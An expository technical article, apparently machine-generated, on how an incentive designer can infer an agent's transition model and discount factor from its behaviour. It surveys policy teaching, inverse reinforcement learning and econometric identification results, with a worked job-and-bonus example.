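# Inferring an agent's transition model and discount factor from its behaviour before designing incentives for it

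## The designer's problem and what it usually takes as known

Incentive design is the study of how one party, the designer, can use rewards to change what another party, the agent, does. The designer can attach rewards to certain situations or actions, but it cannot give the agent orders. A teacher who gives gold stars for checked answers is a designer, and so is a retailer who offers discounts to returning customers. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Economists study such problems in principal-agent theory. Since the 2000s, computer scientists have worked on a version in which the agent plans a long sequence of actions and the designer can watch it act.

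When an agent plans ahead, its response to a payment depends only partly on the payment's size. The agent will work towards a distant reward only if it expects its actions to lead there and a reward that far off still matters to it. Its transition model is what it expects its actions to lead to. Its discount factor is the weight it gives to a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. Neither can be observed directly, yet most work on incentives for planning agents takes both as given and treats only the agent's reward function (its likes and dislikes) as hidden. The obvious recourse for a designer who does not know them is to infer them from the agent's behaviour.

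### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a planning agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, write it as M = {S, A, R, P, γ}. S is the set of states, or situations the agent can be in, and A is the set of actions it can take. R(s) is the reward the agent gets from being in state s. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes, for simplicity, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

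A reward k steps away is worth γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. At γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.60 of the same reward now, and at γ = 0.90 about 0.35. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 10 at γ = 0.90.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action π(s) for every state. Its value function is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the rule:

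V_π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, π(s), s′) V_π(s′)

The value of a state is thus its own reward plus the discounted average value of wherever the policy leads next. A close relative, the Q function, gives the value of taking some action a once and following π from then on:

Q_π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) V_π(s′)

A policy is optimal if, in every state, it picks an action with the highest Q value. If V stands for the value of an optimal policy, this condition becomes the Bellman equation:

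V(s) = R(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states, and a computer can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. In this literature, "planning" means solving the equation.

The running example is an agent with two actions in its start state. It can take a payoff of 1 at once, after which nothing more happens, or commit to a job that it cannot leave, which pays nothing along the way and ends ten steps after the payoff would have come. The designer wants the job done and attaches a bonus B to the final state. If γ is the agent's discount factor, the Bellman equation gives a value of B for the final state, γB for the state before it, and γ¹⁰B for the state in which the job begins. The bonus therefore works only if γ¹⁰B is at least 1. The minimum bonus is 1.67 if γ = 0.95 and 2.87 if γ =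 0.90, so lowering γ by 0.05 raises the minimum by 72 percent.

### Policy teaching

Zhang and Parkes gave the general form of this problem the name "policy teaching". An agent already follows some optimal policy in an MDP. A designer, whom they call the interested party, would like it to follow a target policy π_T instead, and can add a payment Δ(s) to the agent's reward in each state. They call the payments admissible if they meet three conditions. No payment may be negative, so the designer cannot punish. The payments have a discounted expected total V_Δ, which obeys the same recursion as any value function:

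V_Δ(s) = Δ(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, π_T(s), s′) V_Δ(s′)

And this total, counted from the start state, may not exceed a budget D_max.

The designer then needs to know which reward functions would make π_T optimal. The answer comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of rewards from behaviour, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved it in 2000. It takes only a few lines. Let P_a be the matrix with one row for each state, holding the probabilities of the next states if the agent takes action a there. Let P_π be the matrix built the same way from the actions that π prescribes. In this notation the value function satisfies V_π = R + γP_πV_π, and solving for V_π gives V_π = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no single departure from it pays, that is, if R + γP_πV_π is at least R + γP_aV_π in every state and for every action a. The reward R stands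 on both sides and cancels, and so does the positive factor γ. What remains is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The matrix on the right turns rewards into long-run values, and the one on the left compares where the policy's action and the alternative lead.

Given R, the cheapest incentive is the solution of a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

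minimise V_Δ(start)

subject to R_T = R + Δ, (P_πT − P_a)(I − γP_πT)⁻¹R_T ≥ ε for every action a other than the target's, and Δ admissible

The small positive number ε is the strictness margin. Without it, the cheapest incentive would leave the agent indifferent between the target policy and another, and the agent might follow either. Dufton and Larson (2009), in *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, explain that the program omits the rows in which a is the target action because the two matrices agree there. Those rows are zero, and an action can't be better than itself by ε. In the job example, the only remaining comparison is γ¹⁰B − 1 ≥ ε, and a margin of 0.01 raises the smallest bonus from 1.67 to 1.69 or from 2.87 to 2.90, depending on γ.

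Payments attached only to states cannot induce some policies, whatever the budget. Zhang and Parkes give an example with two states, the actions "stay" and "move", and a target policy of staying in both states. Staying is strictly better than moving only in the state with the higher value, so it cannot be strictly better in both. The designer can avoid this problem if it is possible to pay for actions as well as states.

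The problem is also easy only because the target policy is fixed. A companion paper, *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), lets the designer choose whichever policy within its budget serves it best. The paper shows that this version is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist. The proof converts the knapsack problem, a known hard problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, into this one.

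### Where the transition model and the discount factor enter

P appears in the program three times. It determines what each action leads to in the comparison P_πT − P_a, it determines the long-run value of the agent's rewards inside the inverse, and it determines how often the designer will have to pay. The discount factor appears twice, in the inverse and in the designer's expected spending.

Using one γ for both purposes can make the agent who needs the larger bonus look cheaper to influence. In the job example, the bonus is due eleven steps after the start, so the program counts its cost as γ¹¹B. At the smallest sufficient bonus, this cost equals γ, which is 0.95 for the patient agent and 0.90 for the impatient one, even though the designer pays the patient agent 1.67 and the impatient one 2.87. A designer whose patience differs from the agent's would need a second discount factor in both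 the objective and the budget constraint.

In the realistic form of Zhang and Parkes's problem, the designer knows S, A, P and γ and observes the agent's policy, but does not know the reward R. The designer guesses a reward function that fits the policy, then offers an incentive Δ that would induce the target policy if the guess were correct. If the agent does not adopt the target policy, its new policy adds IRL constraints on R + Δ, which rule out the guess and others near it. The designer repeats this until the agent adopts the target policy or no candidate reward is left. Zhang and Parkes prove that the process ends.

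The designer has to offer incentives as well as observe the agent, because it needs to know the size of the agent's rewards as well as their pattern. Five dollars off the price of a car, for example, will not sway a buyer. Doubling every entry of R does not change the agent's behaviour in an unchanged environment, so the designer cannot learn from passive observation how large an incentive has to be.

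R is mathematically easier to treat as the unknown because it enters the IRL constraint linearly. Each observation then adds linear constraints on the candidate rewards, and the surviving set is convex, meaning that any point halfway between two surviving candidates also survives. P and γ sit inside a matrix inverse, so when they are unknown the surviving set need not be convex. Suppose that in the job example the designer knows neither γ nor the worth r of the immediate payoff, and sees the agent accept a bonus B. The designer learns that r is at most γ¹⁰B. The pair r = 0.59B with γ = 0.95 fits this, and so does r = 0.34B with γ = 0.90. The pair halfway between them, r = 0.465B with γ = 0.925, does not, because 0.925¹⁰ is about 0.459. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes) allows any parameters of the agent's decision rule to be unknown, which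 could in principle include γ. But its guarantee of fast learning assumes that the surviving set is convex, and in its worked application, where the agent solves linear programs, only the agent's internal costs are unknown.

Assuming a shared P and γ also simplifies the problem when there are many agents. Dufton and Larson consider a designer who must set one incentive for a whole group, such as the visitors to a website, whose members differ only in R. Each agent adds its own constraints on Δ. Because P and γ are the same for everyone, the constraints for a given state and action are parallel, and the designer can keep the strictest and discard the rest. The program is then no larger for a thousand agents than for one. If the agents differed in P or γ, the constraints would no longer be parallel and this shortcut would fail.

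### The remaining assumptions

Zhang and Parkes number seven assumptions:

1. The states and actions are finite in number.
2. The agent's rewards have a known bound.
3. The agent can compute an optimal policy.
4. The designer observes that policy.
5. Payments simply add to the agent's own reward, so that it plans with R + Δ.
6. The agent's reward function does not change over time.
7. The agent is "myopically rational": it responds to the incentive in front of it and does not consider how its behaviour might affect later offers.

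They concede that the third, sixth and seventh are hard to satisfy, but they expect mild violations to do little harm. They suggest using sampled trajectories when the designer cannot see the full policy. In a footnote, they briefly mention the separate problem of an agent that games the designer's learning process.

Papers use "myopic" in different senses. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020), a myopic agent maximises only its immediate reward, which amounts to γ = 0. Zhang and Parkes's myopic agent may care a great deal about the future, but it does not foresee that the designer will revise the payments.

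The designer's knowledge of P and γ is not on the numbered list. It is part of the definition of the problem, and Zhang and Parkes leave uncertainty about anything other than the reward function to future work. Their own example of such uncertainty is a designer who sees the agent's state imperfectly. In the experiments of the companion paper, parents offer a simulated child incentives to come home from school without stopping at the park. The child's rewards vary at random from one trial to the next, but γ is 0.7 in all of them, and the program that sets the parents' incentives contains the same 0.7. The experiments therefore test how well the method copes with an unknown reward, and they say nothing about an unknown discount factor. (At γ = 0.7 the bonus in the job example would have to be about 35.)

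Later work has relaxed many of the assumptions, but rarely the assumption that the designer knows the agent's transition model and discount factor. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, extend policy teaching to partial observations, to targets that fix the agent's action only in some states, and to strategic agents. Savas, Gupta and Topcu let the agent's reward function be any one of a finite list and look for incentives that work for every function on the list at the lowest worst-case cost. This problem is already PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is even less likely than for an NP-hard problem. They state that their designer knows the transition function, and note that uncertainty about it could not make the computation easier. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, object that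 existing methods depend on an accurate model of how the agent responds, but the errors they guard against come from ties between equally good policies, the way the agent perceives the added rewards, and imperfect rationality.

The assumption persists in work that gives each agent its own P and γ. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, model a designer who makes separate side payments to several agents, each with its own transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor. The algorithm's inputs include the known quantities in the agents' MDPs.

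Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, do treat these differences as something to infer. Their designer chooses incentives that make different types of agent behave differently, so that it can identify an agent's type from its behaviour. The types may differ in dynamics, discount factor or reward. They report that no earlier method explicitly addressed recognising agents by their dynamics, and give the example of people who operate robots remotely. All of these operators want to finish the task, but the less skilled ones get different results. The designer still starts with a complete model of each type and only has to work out which one it faces.

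### Three sets of transition probabilities

"The dynamics" of an agent's environment can mean the true probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes (P_true), the agent's believed transition model, which it plans with (P_agent), or the probabilities the designer uses in its calculations (P_designer). The programs above use one symbol for all three. An agent that solves the true MDP, as in policy teaching, has correct beliefs by definition, and so does a designer who knows that MDP. In their general framework, Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent fully perceives everything in the environment that affects its decisions.

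If the agent's beliefs are correct, the designer can estimate P from records of states, actions and next states, without a theory of the agent's mind. The estimate of P(s, a, s′) is the fraction of times that taking action a in state s led to s′. *Reward Advancement* (2019) uses roughly this approach. When the transition probabilities are missing, it uses samples from the agent's recorded trajectories in their place when calculating the incentives.

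The records have gaps, however, because an agent that always takes the same action in a given state leaves no evidence about where the other actions lead. The IRL constraint requires P_a for every action. In the job example, the agent takes the payoff of 1 every time before any bonus is offered, so the designer cannot learn from watching it how often the job reaches its end. The designer would have to observe other agents, try the job directly, or pay someone to try it.

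Mistaken beliefs are the hard case, because no amount of such data reveals them. Suppose that the job always ends in the bonus, but an agent with γ = 0.95 believes that each of the ten steps carries a 5 percent risk of cancellation. The agent discounts the bonus by (0.95 × 0.95)¹⁰, about 0.36, and will not commit for less than 2.79. A designer who has correctly estimated P_true and assumes that the agent shares this estimate offers 1.67, and the agent declines. If instead the risk is real and the agent is unaware of it, the agent accepts 1.67. The job reaches the bonus about 60 percent of the time, so the designer pays 1.00 on average. An agent that knew of the risk would have required 2.79, which would have cost the designer 1.67 on average.

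Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, build this distinction into the design problem. They note that earlier formulations of the principal-agent MDP they build on had both parties share one model of the world. In theirs, the designer knows P_true, the agent plans with P_agent over a fixed number of steps, and a payment b(s, s′) depends on the present state and the next one. To induce action a in state s at least cost, the designer solves

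minimise Σ_s′ P_true(s, a, s′) b(s, s′)

subject to Σ_s′ P_agent(s, a, s′) [V(s′) + b(s, s′)] − c(s, a) being at least as large as the same expression for any other action, and b ≥ 0

Here c is the agent's cost of acting and V is its estimate of the next state's value. The constraint uses the agent's beliefs because they determine whether it will act, and the objective uses the true probabilities because they determine what the designer will pay.

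They compared shared and differing beliefs in 20 trials on small random problems with five states, three actions and three steps. When beliefs differed, the designer promised more but paid less and did better overall, while the agent received less than it expected. This can happen because the program's cheapest contract attaches payments to outcomes whose likelihood the agent overestimates. The designer knew the agent's beliefs exactly in these trials, so the results show the benefit of that knowledge but not how well a designer would do without it.

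The designer can get that knowledge only from the agent's choices. Yılmaz and colleagues point out that every recorded transition comes from the true probabilities, whatever the agent believes, so its beliefs affect the data only through the actions it picks. Even when those beliefs are accurate, the designer must still infer the discount factor γ from the agent's choices. A designer can measure the true transition probabilities, but nothing outside the agent corresponds to γ.

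## Theorems on what choices reveal about the discount factor

Most theorems on inferring a discount factor from choices come from econometrics. Econometricians say that data identify a parameter if unlimited data of that kind would narrow it to one value, and set-identify it if several values would remain. Without assumptions about the agent's rewards, every value of the discount factor γ fits the agent's choices equally well, so an observer has to make some such assumption to narrow it down.

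### The dynamic discrete choice model

The standard model in this literature is the dynamic discrete choice model, a Markov decision process with noise in the agent's choices. In each step the agent sees the state s and, for each action a, a shock η_a that the observer does not see, such as a passing mood or inconvenience. Taking action a gives the agent R(s, a) + η_a. Rewards here depend on actions as well as states, so in the job example the payoff comes in the same step as the choice and the bonus comes ten steps later.

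The shocks are independent across actions and over time. They follow the type-1 extreme value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. Before its shock, an action has the value

v(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

where V(s′) is what the agent expects to get from s′ onwards if it picks the best action once it has seen the shocks there. With this distribution, the probability p_a(s) that the agent takes action a in state s has the logit form:

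p_a(s) = exp v(s, a) / Σ_b exp v(s, b)

It follows that the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their values, and that V(s) = v(s, a) − ln p_a(s) for every action a. For example, if the agent has two actions and takes one 55 percent of the time, that action is worth 0.20 more than the other. The noise sets the unit of value, so adding 1 to an action's reward multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

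The theorems assume that the observer has unlimited records and so knows every choice and transition probability exactly. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about the transitions are correct.

### Why any discount factor fits

The economist John Rust showed in 1994 that such records do not identify the discount factor. Economists now usually cite the version of this result that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar gave in 2002. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) gives a proof that constructs the rewards explicitly.

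Action 0 is the reference action, and its reward is set to zero in every state. Any choices are consistent with this convention, because choices depend only on differences in value. Let p_a list the probability of action a in each state, and let m = −ln p_0. Let γ be any number in [0, 1).

1. For the reference action, V = v_0 + m and v_0 = γP_0V. Together these give V = (I − γP_0)⁻¹m.
2. Give every other action the value v_a = V + ln p_a. The logit formula then reproduces the observed frequencies.
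3. Subtract the discounted future to get the rewards: R_a = v_a − γP_aV = ln p_a + (I − γP_a)(I − γP_0)⁻¹m.

The last line contains only data and the chosen γ. An agent with that discount factor and those rewards would behave exactly as the observed agent does, and the same construction works for any other γ. Similarly, in the job example, a less patient agent accepts the same bonus if it values the immediate payoff less.

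Abbring and Daljord note that applied researchers usually respond by fixing γ at a plausible value such as 0.95.

### Exclusion restrictions

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some change alters the agent's future prospects but not its present reward. Abbring and Daljord illustrate it with a petrol station's reward scheme. A tank of petrol is presumably worth the same to a driver today however many points they have, but more points bring the next reward closer. If drivers buy more often as their points add up, they must care about the future. If nothing varies in this way, a designer may be able to create the variation with payments.

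In symbols, the simplest restriction is R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) for two states s₁ and s₂. The log-odds of a against the reference action are

ln p_a − ln p_0 = R_a + γ(P_a − P_0)(I − γP_0)⁻¹m

Subtracting this equation at s₂ from the same equation at s₁ removes the unknown reward. Let L be the resulting difference in log-odds, or the "choice response", and let d be the row of numbers P_a(s₁) − P_0(s₁) − P_a(s₂) + P_0(s₂). Then

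L = γ d (I − γP_0)⁻¹ m

This is Abbring and Daljord's moment condition. The observer knows L, d, P_0 and m from the records, so γ is the only unknown. For any γ that solves the equation, there are rewards that fit the choices and satisfy the restriction.

One such restriction may not be enough to identify γ, although many applied papers assumed it is. In the job example, suppose the agent sometimes faces a job of ten steps and sometimes one of five, with the same known bonus B and the same unknown immediate payoff r. The log-odds of taking the job are γ¹⁰B − r for the ten-step job and γ⁵B − r for the five-step job, so they differ by (γ⁵ − γ¹⁰)B. If the observed difference is 0.24B, both γ = 0.83 and γ = 0.90 solve the equation. A weak response to the job's length can come from a very impatient agent, who ignores both bonuses, or from a very patient one, who hardly minds five more steps.

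Abbring and Daljord give a numerical example with three states and two actions:

| State | Probability of action 1 | Next state after action 1 (1, 2, 3) | Next state after action 0 (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.90, 0, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | not needed | 0, 1, 0 |

Action 1 has the same reward in states 1 and 2. The choice response L is 0.04, d is (−0.65, 0.90, −0.25) and m is (0.69, 0.67, 0.11). As γ rises from 0, the right-hand side of the moment condition rises from 0 to a peak and then falls, equalling 0.04 at both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95. The agent cares much more about the future at the higher γ, but this is offset because its prospects in the two states differ by only about 0.04, compared with about 0.12 at the lower γ. The formula for R_a then gives action 1 a reward in both states of 0.08 if γ = 0.34 and 0.28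 if γ = 0.95.

The two agents behave identically in this environment but would respond very differently to a deferred payment. In the original job example, where the immediate payoff is 1, the smallest sufficient bonus is 1.67 for γ = 0.95 and about 48,000 for γ = 0.34.

Magnac and Thesmar had proved that a different exclusion restriction does identify γ, and Abbring and Daljord think that applied papers often cite this result by mistake. The restriction requires two states to have the same "current value", which is the difference in value between taking action a now, the reference action next and the best actions after that, and taking the reference action twice and then the best actions. The moment condition then reduces to L = γdm, which has one solution, γ = 0.31 for the data in the table. But the current value includes discounted future rewards, and Abbring and Daljord argue that it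 is hard to think of real situations in which it would be the same in two states.

An exclusion restriction can also be incompatible with the data. If the agent took action 1 in state 2 with probability 0.48 instead of 0.49, L would be 0.08, and no γ would solve the moment condition. The observer would then know that some assumption was wrong. Finding a solution is weaker evidence that the assumptions are right, since a false restriction may also have one.

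### How many discount factors remain

The number of solutions is limited because the right-hand side of the moment condition is a power series in γ:

γ d (I + γP_0 + γ²P_0² + …) m

The series converges whenever γ is below 1. A non-constant function of this kind cannot have infinitely many solutions clustered around a point inside the interval where it converges. Abbring and Daljord conclude that only finitely many values of γ below any fixed limit, such as 0.99, can solve the condition. They require L or dm to be nonzero, which rules out the case where both sides are zero for every γ.

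Their theorem leaves open whether infinitely many solutions could accumulate near 1. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, rule this out by multiplying the moment condition by the determinant of I − γP_0, which turns it into a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of states J. They show that γ = 1, which the model excludes, is always a root, so at most J − 1 admissible values remain. The three-state example has two solutions, so it reaches this limit.

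Some problems have a single solution because the series stops after its first term. Rust's best-known application, from 1987, is about Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses and decided each period whether to run a bus as usual or replace its engine. Replacement is the reference action, and it resets the engine's mileage to zero whatever it was before, so every row of P_0 is the same. The entries of d sum to zero, so dP_0 = 0 and every later term vanishes. This leaves L = γdm, or γ = L/(dm). If two mileages have the same running cost but Zurcher replaces engines more often at the higher one, the difference must come from his concern for the future. Abbring and Daljord admit that equal running costs may be a doubtful assumption for buses.

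The same argument works for a decision to stop permanently, such as a firm's exit from a market, because the value of having stopped does not depend on the earlier state. More generally, the effect of the first choice may disappear after the agent takes the reference action ρ times in a row, a property economists call finite dependence. The moment condition is then a polynomial of degree at most ρ, so it has at most ρ solutions.

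Choices can reveal the discount factor γ only if they have future consequences. Abbring and Daljord consider a firm that can enter and leave a market freely. However patient the firm is, its best strategy is to maximise present profit in each period, so its entries and exits carry no information about γ.

A single solution is also possible without finite dependence if the right-hand side always rises with γ. In another of their examples, a worker moves between three levels of experience. Working may raise her level, not working may lower it, and only the top level pays well. Work has the same present reward at the two lower levels, yet she works 44 percent of the time at the lowest level and 56 percent at the middle level. More experience always improves her prospects, so every term of the series has the same sign, and only γ = 0.80 fits.

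Several exclusion restrictions together can identify the discount factor when one alone cannot. Abbring and Daljord give an example in which one moment condition allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90 and a second allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. They conjecture that this is typical but warn against relying on it with limited data. When they changed the choice probabilities by amounts too small to show at two decimal places, the solutions moved to 0.16 and 0.91 for one condition and to 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, so no value satisfied both. An illustrative estimate that allows for such errors includes every discount factor from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91.

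### Final periods, formulas and shapes

If the agent's problem has a known last period T, the choice in that period has no future to consider. The log-odds then equal the reward R(s, a) itself. If rewards do not change over time, the observer can carry them back one period:

log-odds at T − 1, minus log-odds at T = γ [P_a(s) − P_0(s)] m_T

Here m_T is m computed from the last period's choices. The equation is linear in γ, so it has one solution as long as the two actions lead to different prospects. Abbring and Daljord extend the argument to restrictions that link earlier periods. There are then at most as many solutions as periods from the earliest one used to the last. The observer usually has to see the agent's behaviour through the last period, although finite dependence can relax this requirement.

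The observer can also narrow down γ by assuming a formula for the rewards. If the cost of running a bus is proportional to its mileage, for instance, one unknown slope replaces a separate unknown cost for each mileage. Most values of γ would imply costs that do not lie on a straight line, so the observer can discard them. Komarova and colleagues proved in 2018 that assumptions of this kind can identify γ without an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord object that researchers often choose such formulas for convenience. If a study uses both a formula and an exclusion restriction, readers cannot tell which one produced the estimate. They suggest estimating γ from the moment condition first and the rewards afterwards, so that a wrong formula cannot distort the estimate of γ.

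Hao and colleagues make weaker assumptions about the shape of the reward function. Economic theory may imply, for example, that a reward rises with some variable (monotonicity) or that it rises by less and less (concavity). Each γ implies a particular set of rewards, so the observer can calculate them and reject any γ that gives the wrong shape. Each requirement is a polynomial inequality in γ, and the values of γ that satisfy all of them form one or more intervals.

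In a simulated model of market entry with a true γ of 0.95, the inequalities narrowed γ to between 0.939 and 0.972. Equalities can narrow γ further, and in the same model, assuming that the effect of one variable on the reward does not depend on another was enough to identify it. When Hao and colleagues applied monotonicity to the crop choices of a group of Iowa farmers, the interval was 0.681 to 0.848, entirely below the usually assumed range of 0.9 to 0.99. Even intervals this narrow matter for deferred incentives. In the job example, the smallest sufficient bonus ranges from 1.33 to 1.88 across the simulated interval and from about 5 to 47 across the farmers' interval.

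Their method also avoids setting the reference action's reward to zero. That convention is harmless for fitting past choices, but it can change predictions about behaviour in an altered environment, which a designer needs. In one example, they assume that a firm's running costs, entry costs and scrap value do not vary with demand, and that the observer knows its operating profit. The observer can then recover γ, but still cannot separate the three unknown amounts.

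### The role of noise

Noise in the agent's choices makes γ easier to infer. Suppose the observer in the job example knows that the immediate payoff is 1 and the bonus is 2. If the agent always takes the better option and the observer sees it take the job, then 2γ¹⁰ is at least 1, so γ is at least 0.933. Further observations of the same choice add nothing. If the agent is noisy and takes the job 55 percent of the time, the log-odds are 0.20, so 2γ¹⁰ − 1 = 0.20 and γ = 0.95.

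The same holds in larger problems. An optimal policy satisfies the inequality from inverse reinforcement learning, and with known rewards the inequality usually holds over a range of γ. If the rewards are unknown and can depend on actions, the policy gives no information about γ, because a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else makes its policy optimal at every discount factor. The designer in policy teaching observes an optimal agent of this kind, so it could not learn γ from observation alone.

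The extra information from noisy choices depends on knowing the distribution of the noise. In the three-state example, a one-percentage-point difference in choice probability corresponds to a difference in value of 0.04 only because of the slope of the logit curve near one half. Under a differently shaped distribution, the same percentage point would correspond to a larger or smaller difference in value, and the solutions for γ would change. Abbring and Daljord report a result by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang for a model in which the rewards follow a known formula: γ is only set-identified once the noise may depart from the assumed distribution. If the observer assumes only that the noise is continuous and that past shocks do not carry over, every γ between 0 and 1 remains possible. In the unrestricted model, choice data cannot show which noise distribution is correct, because that model fits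 any choices under any known continuous distribution.

### Present bias and other kinds of discounting

A discount factor describes an agent completely only if it discounts exponentially, giving a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point to extensive behavioural evidence that hyperbolic discounting, with weights 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Economists often use a simpler form with two parameters, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A reward now has weight 1, and a reward t steps away has weight βγᵗ. The present-bias factor β is at most 1 and lowers the weight of everything that is not immediate. (Economists who write β for present bias usually write δ for γ.)

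With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, a bonus of 2 in the job example is worth 0.60 to the agent now, so the agent takes the immediate payoff of 1. If the agent had to decide one step ahead, both payoffs would lie in the future, β would cancel from the comparison, and the agent would choose the job because 1.20 is greater than 1. This change is called a preference reversal. Only exponential discounting rules it out in every situation.

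The observer must then also know how the agent deals with its own reversals. Skalse and Abate use a gym membership as an example. Joining costs 1, exercising in the next step costs 16, and the benefit in the step after that is worth 30. The discount weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. At the start the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, but once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. They distinguish three types of agent:

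- A resolute agent keeps to its first plan, so it joins and exercises.
- A naive agent expects to keep to the plan but doesn't, so it joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never joins.

All three have the same rewards and the same discount function. In an exponential model, the three types would behave in the same way.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study the sophisticated type. They extend the negative result by showing that, for any β and γ, some set of rewards reproduces the choices exactly. With two unknowns, the observer now needs at least two exclusion restrictions.

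Their simplest example has three periods. In period 2, the agent weighs its prospects in period 3 by βγ. A restriction on period-2 rewards therefore gives L₂ = βγdm₃, which identifies the product βγ but neither factor. The second restriction is on period 1 and gives

L₁ = βγ d [m₂ + (βγP_0 + (1 − β)γP̄)m₃]

where P̄ averages the transition probabilities over what the agent actually does in period 2. The term with 1 − β arises because the agent in period 1 knows that its later self will give period 3 less weight than it would like. Since βγ is already known and (1 − β)γ equals γ − βγ, the equation is linear in γ and has at most one solution. With longer horizons there can be more. If the two restrictions apply to periods t_a and t_b of T, and the two equations share no common factor, at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) pairs of β and γ fit.

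In simulations of the three-period model, Abbring and colleagues could estimate the product βγ precisely, but β and γ individually only poorly, because the two enter the equations in almost interchangeable ways. For example, a product of 0.76 is compatible with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.95, and also with β = 0.95 and γ = 0.8. Both pairs discount a reward one step away equally, but the smallest sufficient bonus in the job example is 2.09 under the first pair and 9.80 under the second. Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions capture preference reversals badly. They suggest looking for agents who are willing to restrict their own future choices, as a sophisticated present-biased agent may want to do, for example by locking away savings.

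*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2021) uses changes in choice probabilities over time instead. For a sophisticated agent with a finite horizon, these changes identify β, γ and the rewards.

Naive agents are harder to analyse. The method of Abbring and colleagues uses the agent's actual later choices in place of its expectations, which works only if the agent predicts its own behaviour correctly. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang claimed in 2015 to have identified a model that included partly naive agents, but Abbring and Daljord have argued that the main claim has no implications for identification and that its proof is wrong. *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, a study of demand for mosquito nets in India, considers a population containing several types of agent. It gives conditions that identify the preferences of exponential and sophisticated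 agents, but that narrow the preferences of naive and partly naive agents only to a set of values.

Skalse and Abate instead ask how much noisy choices reveal about the rewards when the observer already knows the transition model and the discount function. They show that the choices determine the rewards only up to potential shaping, which shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. With exponential discounting, potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. The discounted additions along a path sum to a constant that depends only on the starting state, so behaviour does not change.

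They cancel only at the agent's own γ. An agent with another discount factor γ′ gets an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) for each state s′ it reaches, and a large enough Φ can change what it does. Skalse and Abate prove a general version for resolute, naive and sophisticated agents. Suppose two discount functions give different relative weights to a reward one step away. Then, in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, for any reward function there is another that leads to the same behaviour under the observed agent's discount function but different behaviour under the other. A designer who infers a present-biased person's rewards from their behaviour therefore cannot use those rewards to work out what that person would do if they were more patient.

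## Theorems on what choices reveal about the transition model

The theorems on the discount factor assume that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct. Without that assumption, the agent's goals, beliefs and patience are all unknown, and different combinations of the three can produce the same choices. A designer who infers the wrong combination will predict the wrong response to an incentive.

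### How desire, belief and patience stand in for one another

In the job example, suppose the agent thinks the designer will pay the bonus B with probability q. Let r be the value of the immediate payoff and k the number of steps between that payoff and the bonus. The agent takes the job if qγᵏB is at least r, so the smallest bonus it will accept is r/(qγᵏ). Suppose k = 10 and the designer raises the offer gradually until the agent accepts at 2. That gives one equation, r/(qγ¹⁰) = 2, with three unknowns, r, q and γ. The table shows four agents who fit it. The fourth expects the designer to pay at the end only if the job survives, and thinks it survives each step with probability 0.982.

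| Agent | γ | r | Belief about the bonus | Least bonus, 10 steps | Least bonus, 20 steps | Least bonus, 20 steps with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 0.933 | 1 | Certain | 2.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Doubts the payment | 0.95 | 1 | q = 0.835 | 2.00 | 3.34 | 2.79 |
| Likes the immediate payoff more | 0.95 | 1.20 | Certain | 2.00 | 3.34 | 3.34 |
| Fears cancellation | 0.95 | 1 | 0.982 per step | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.79 |

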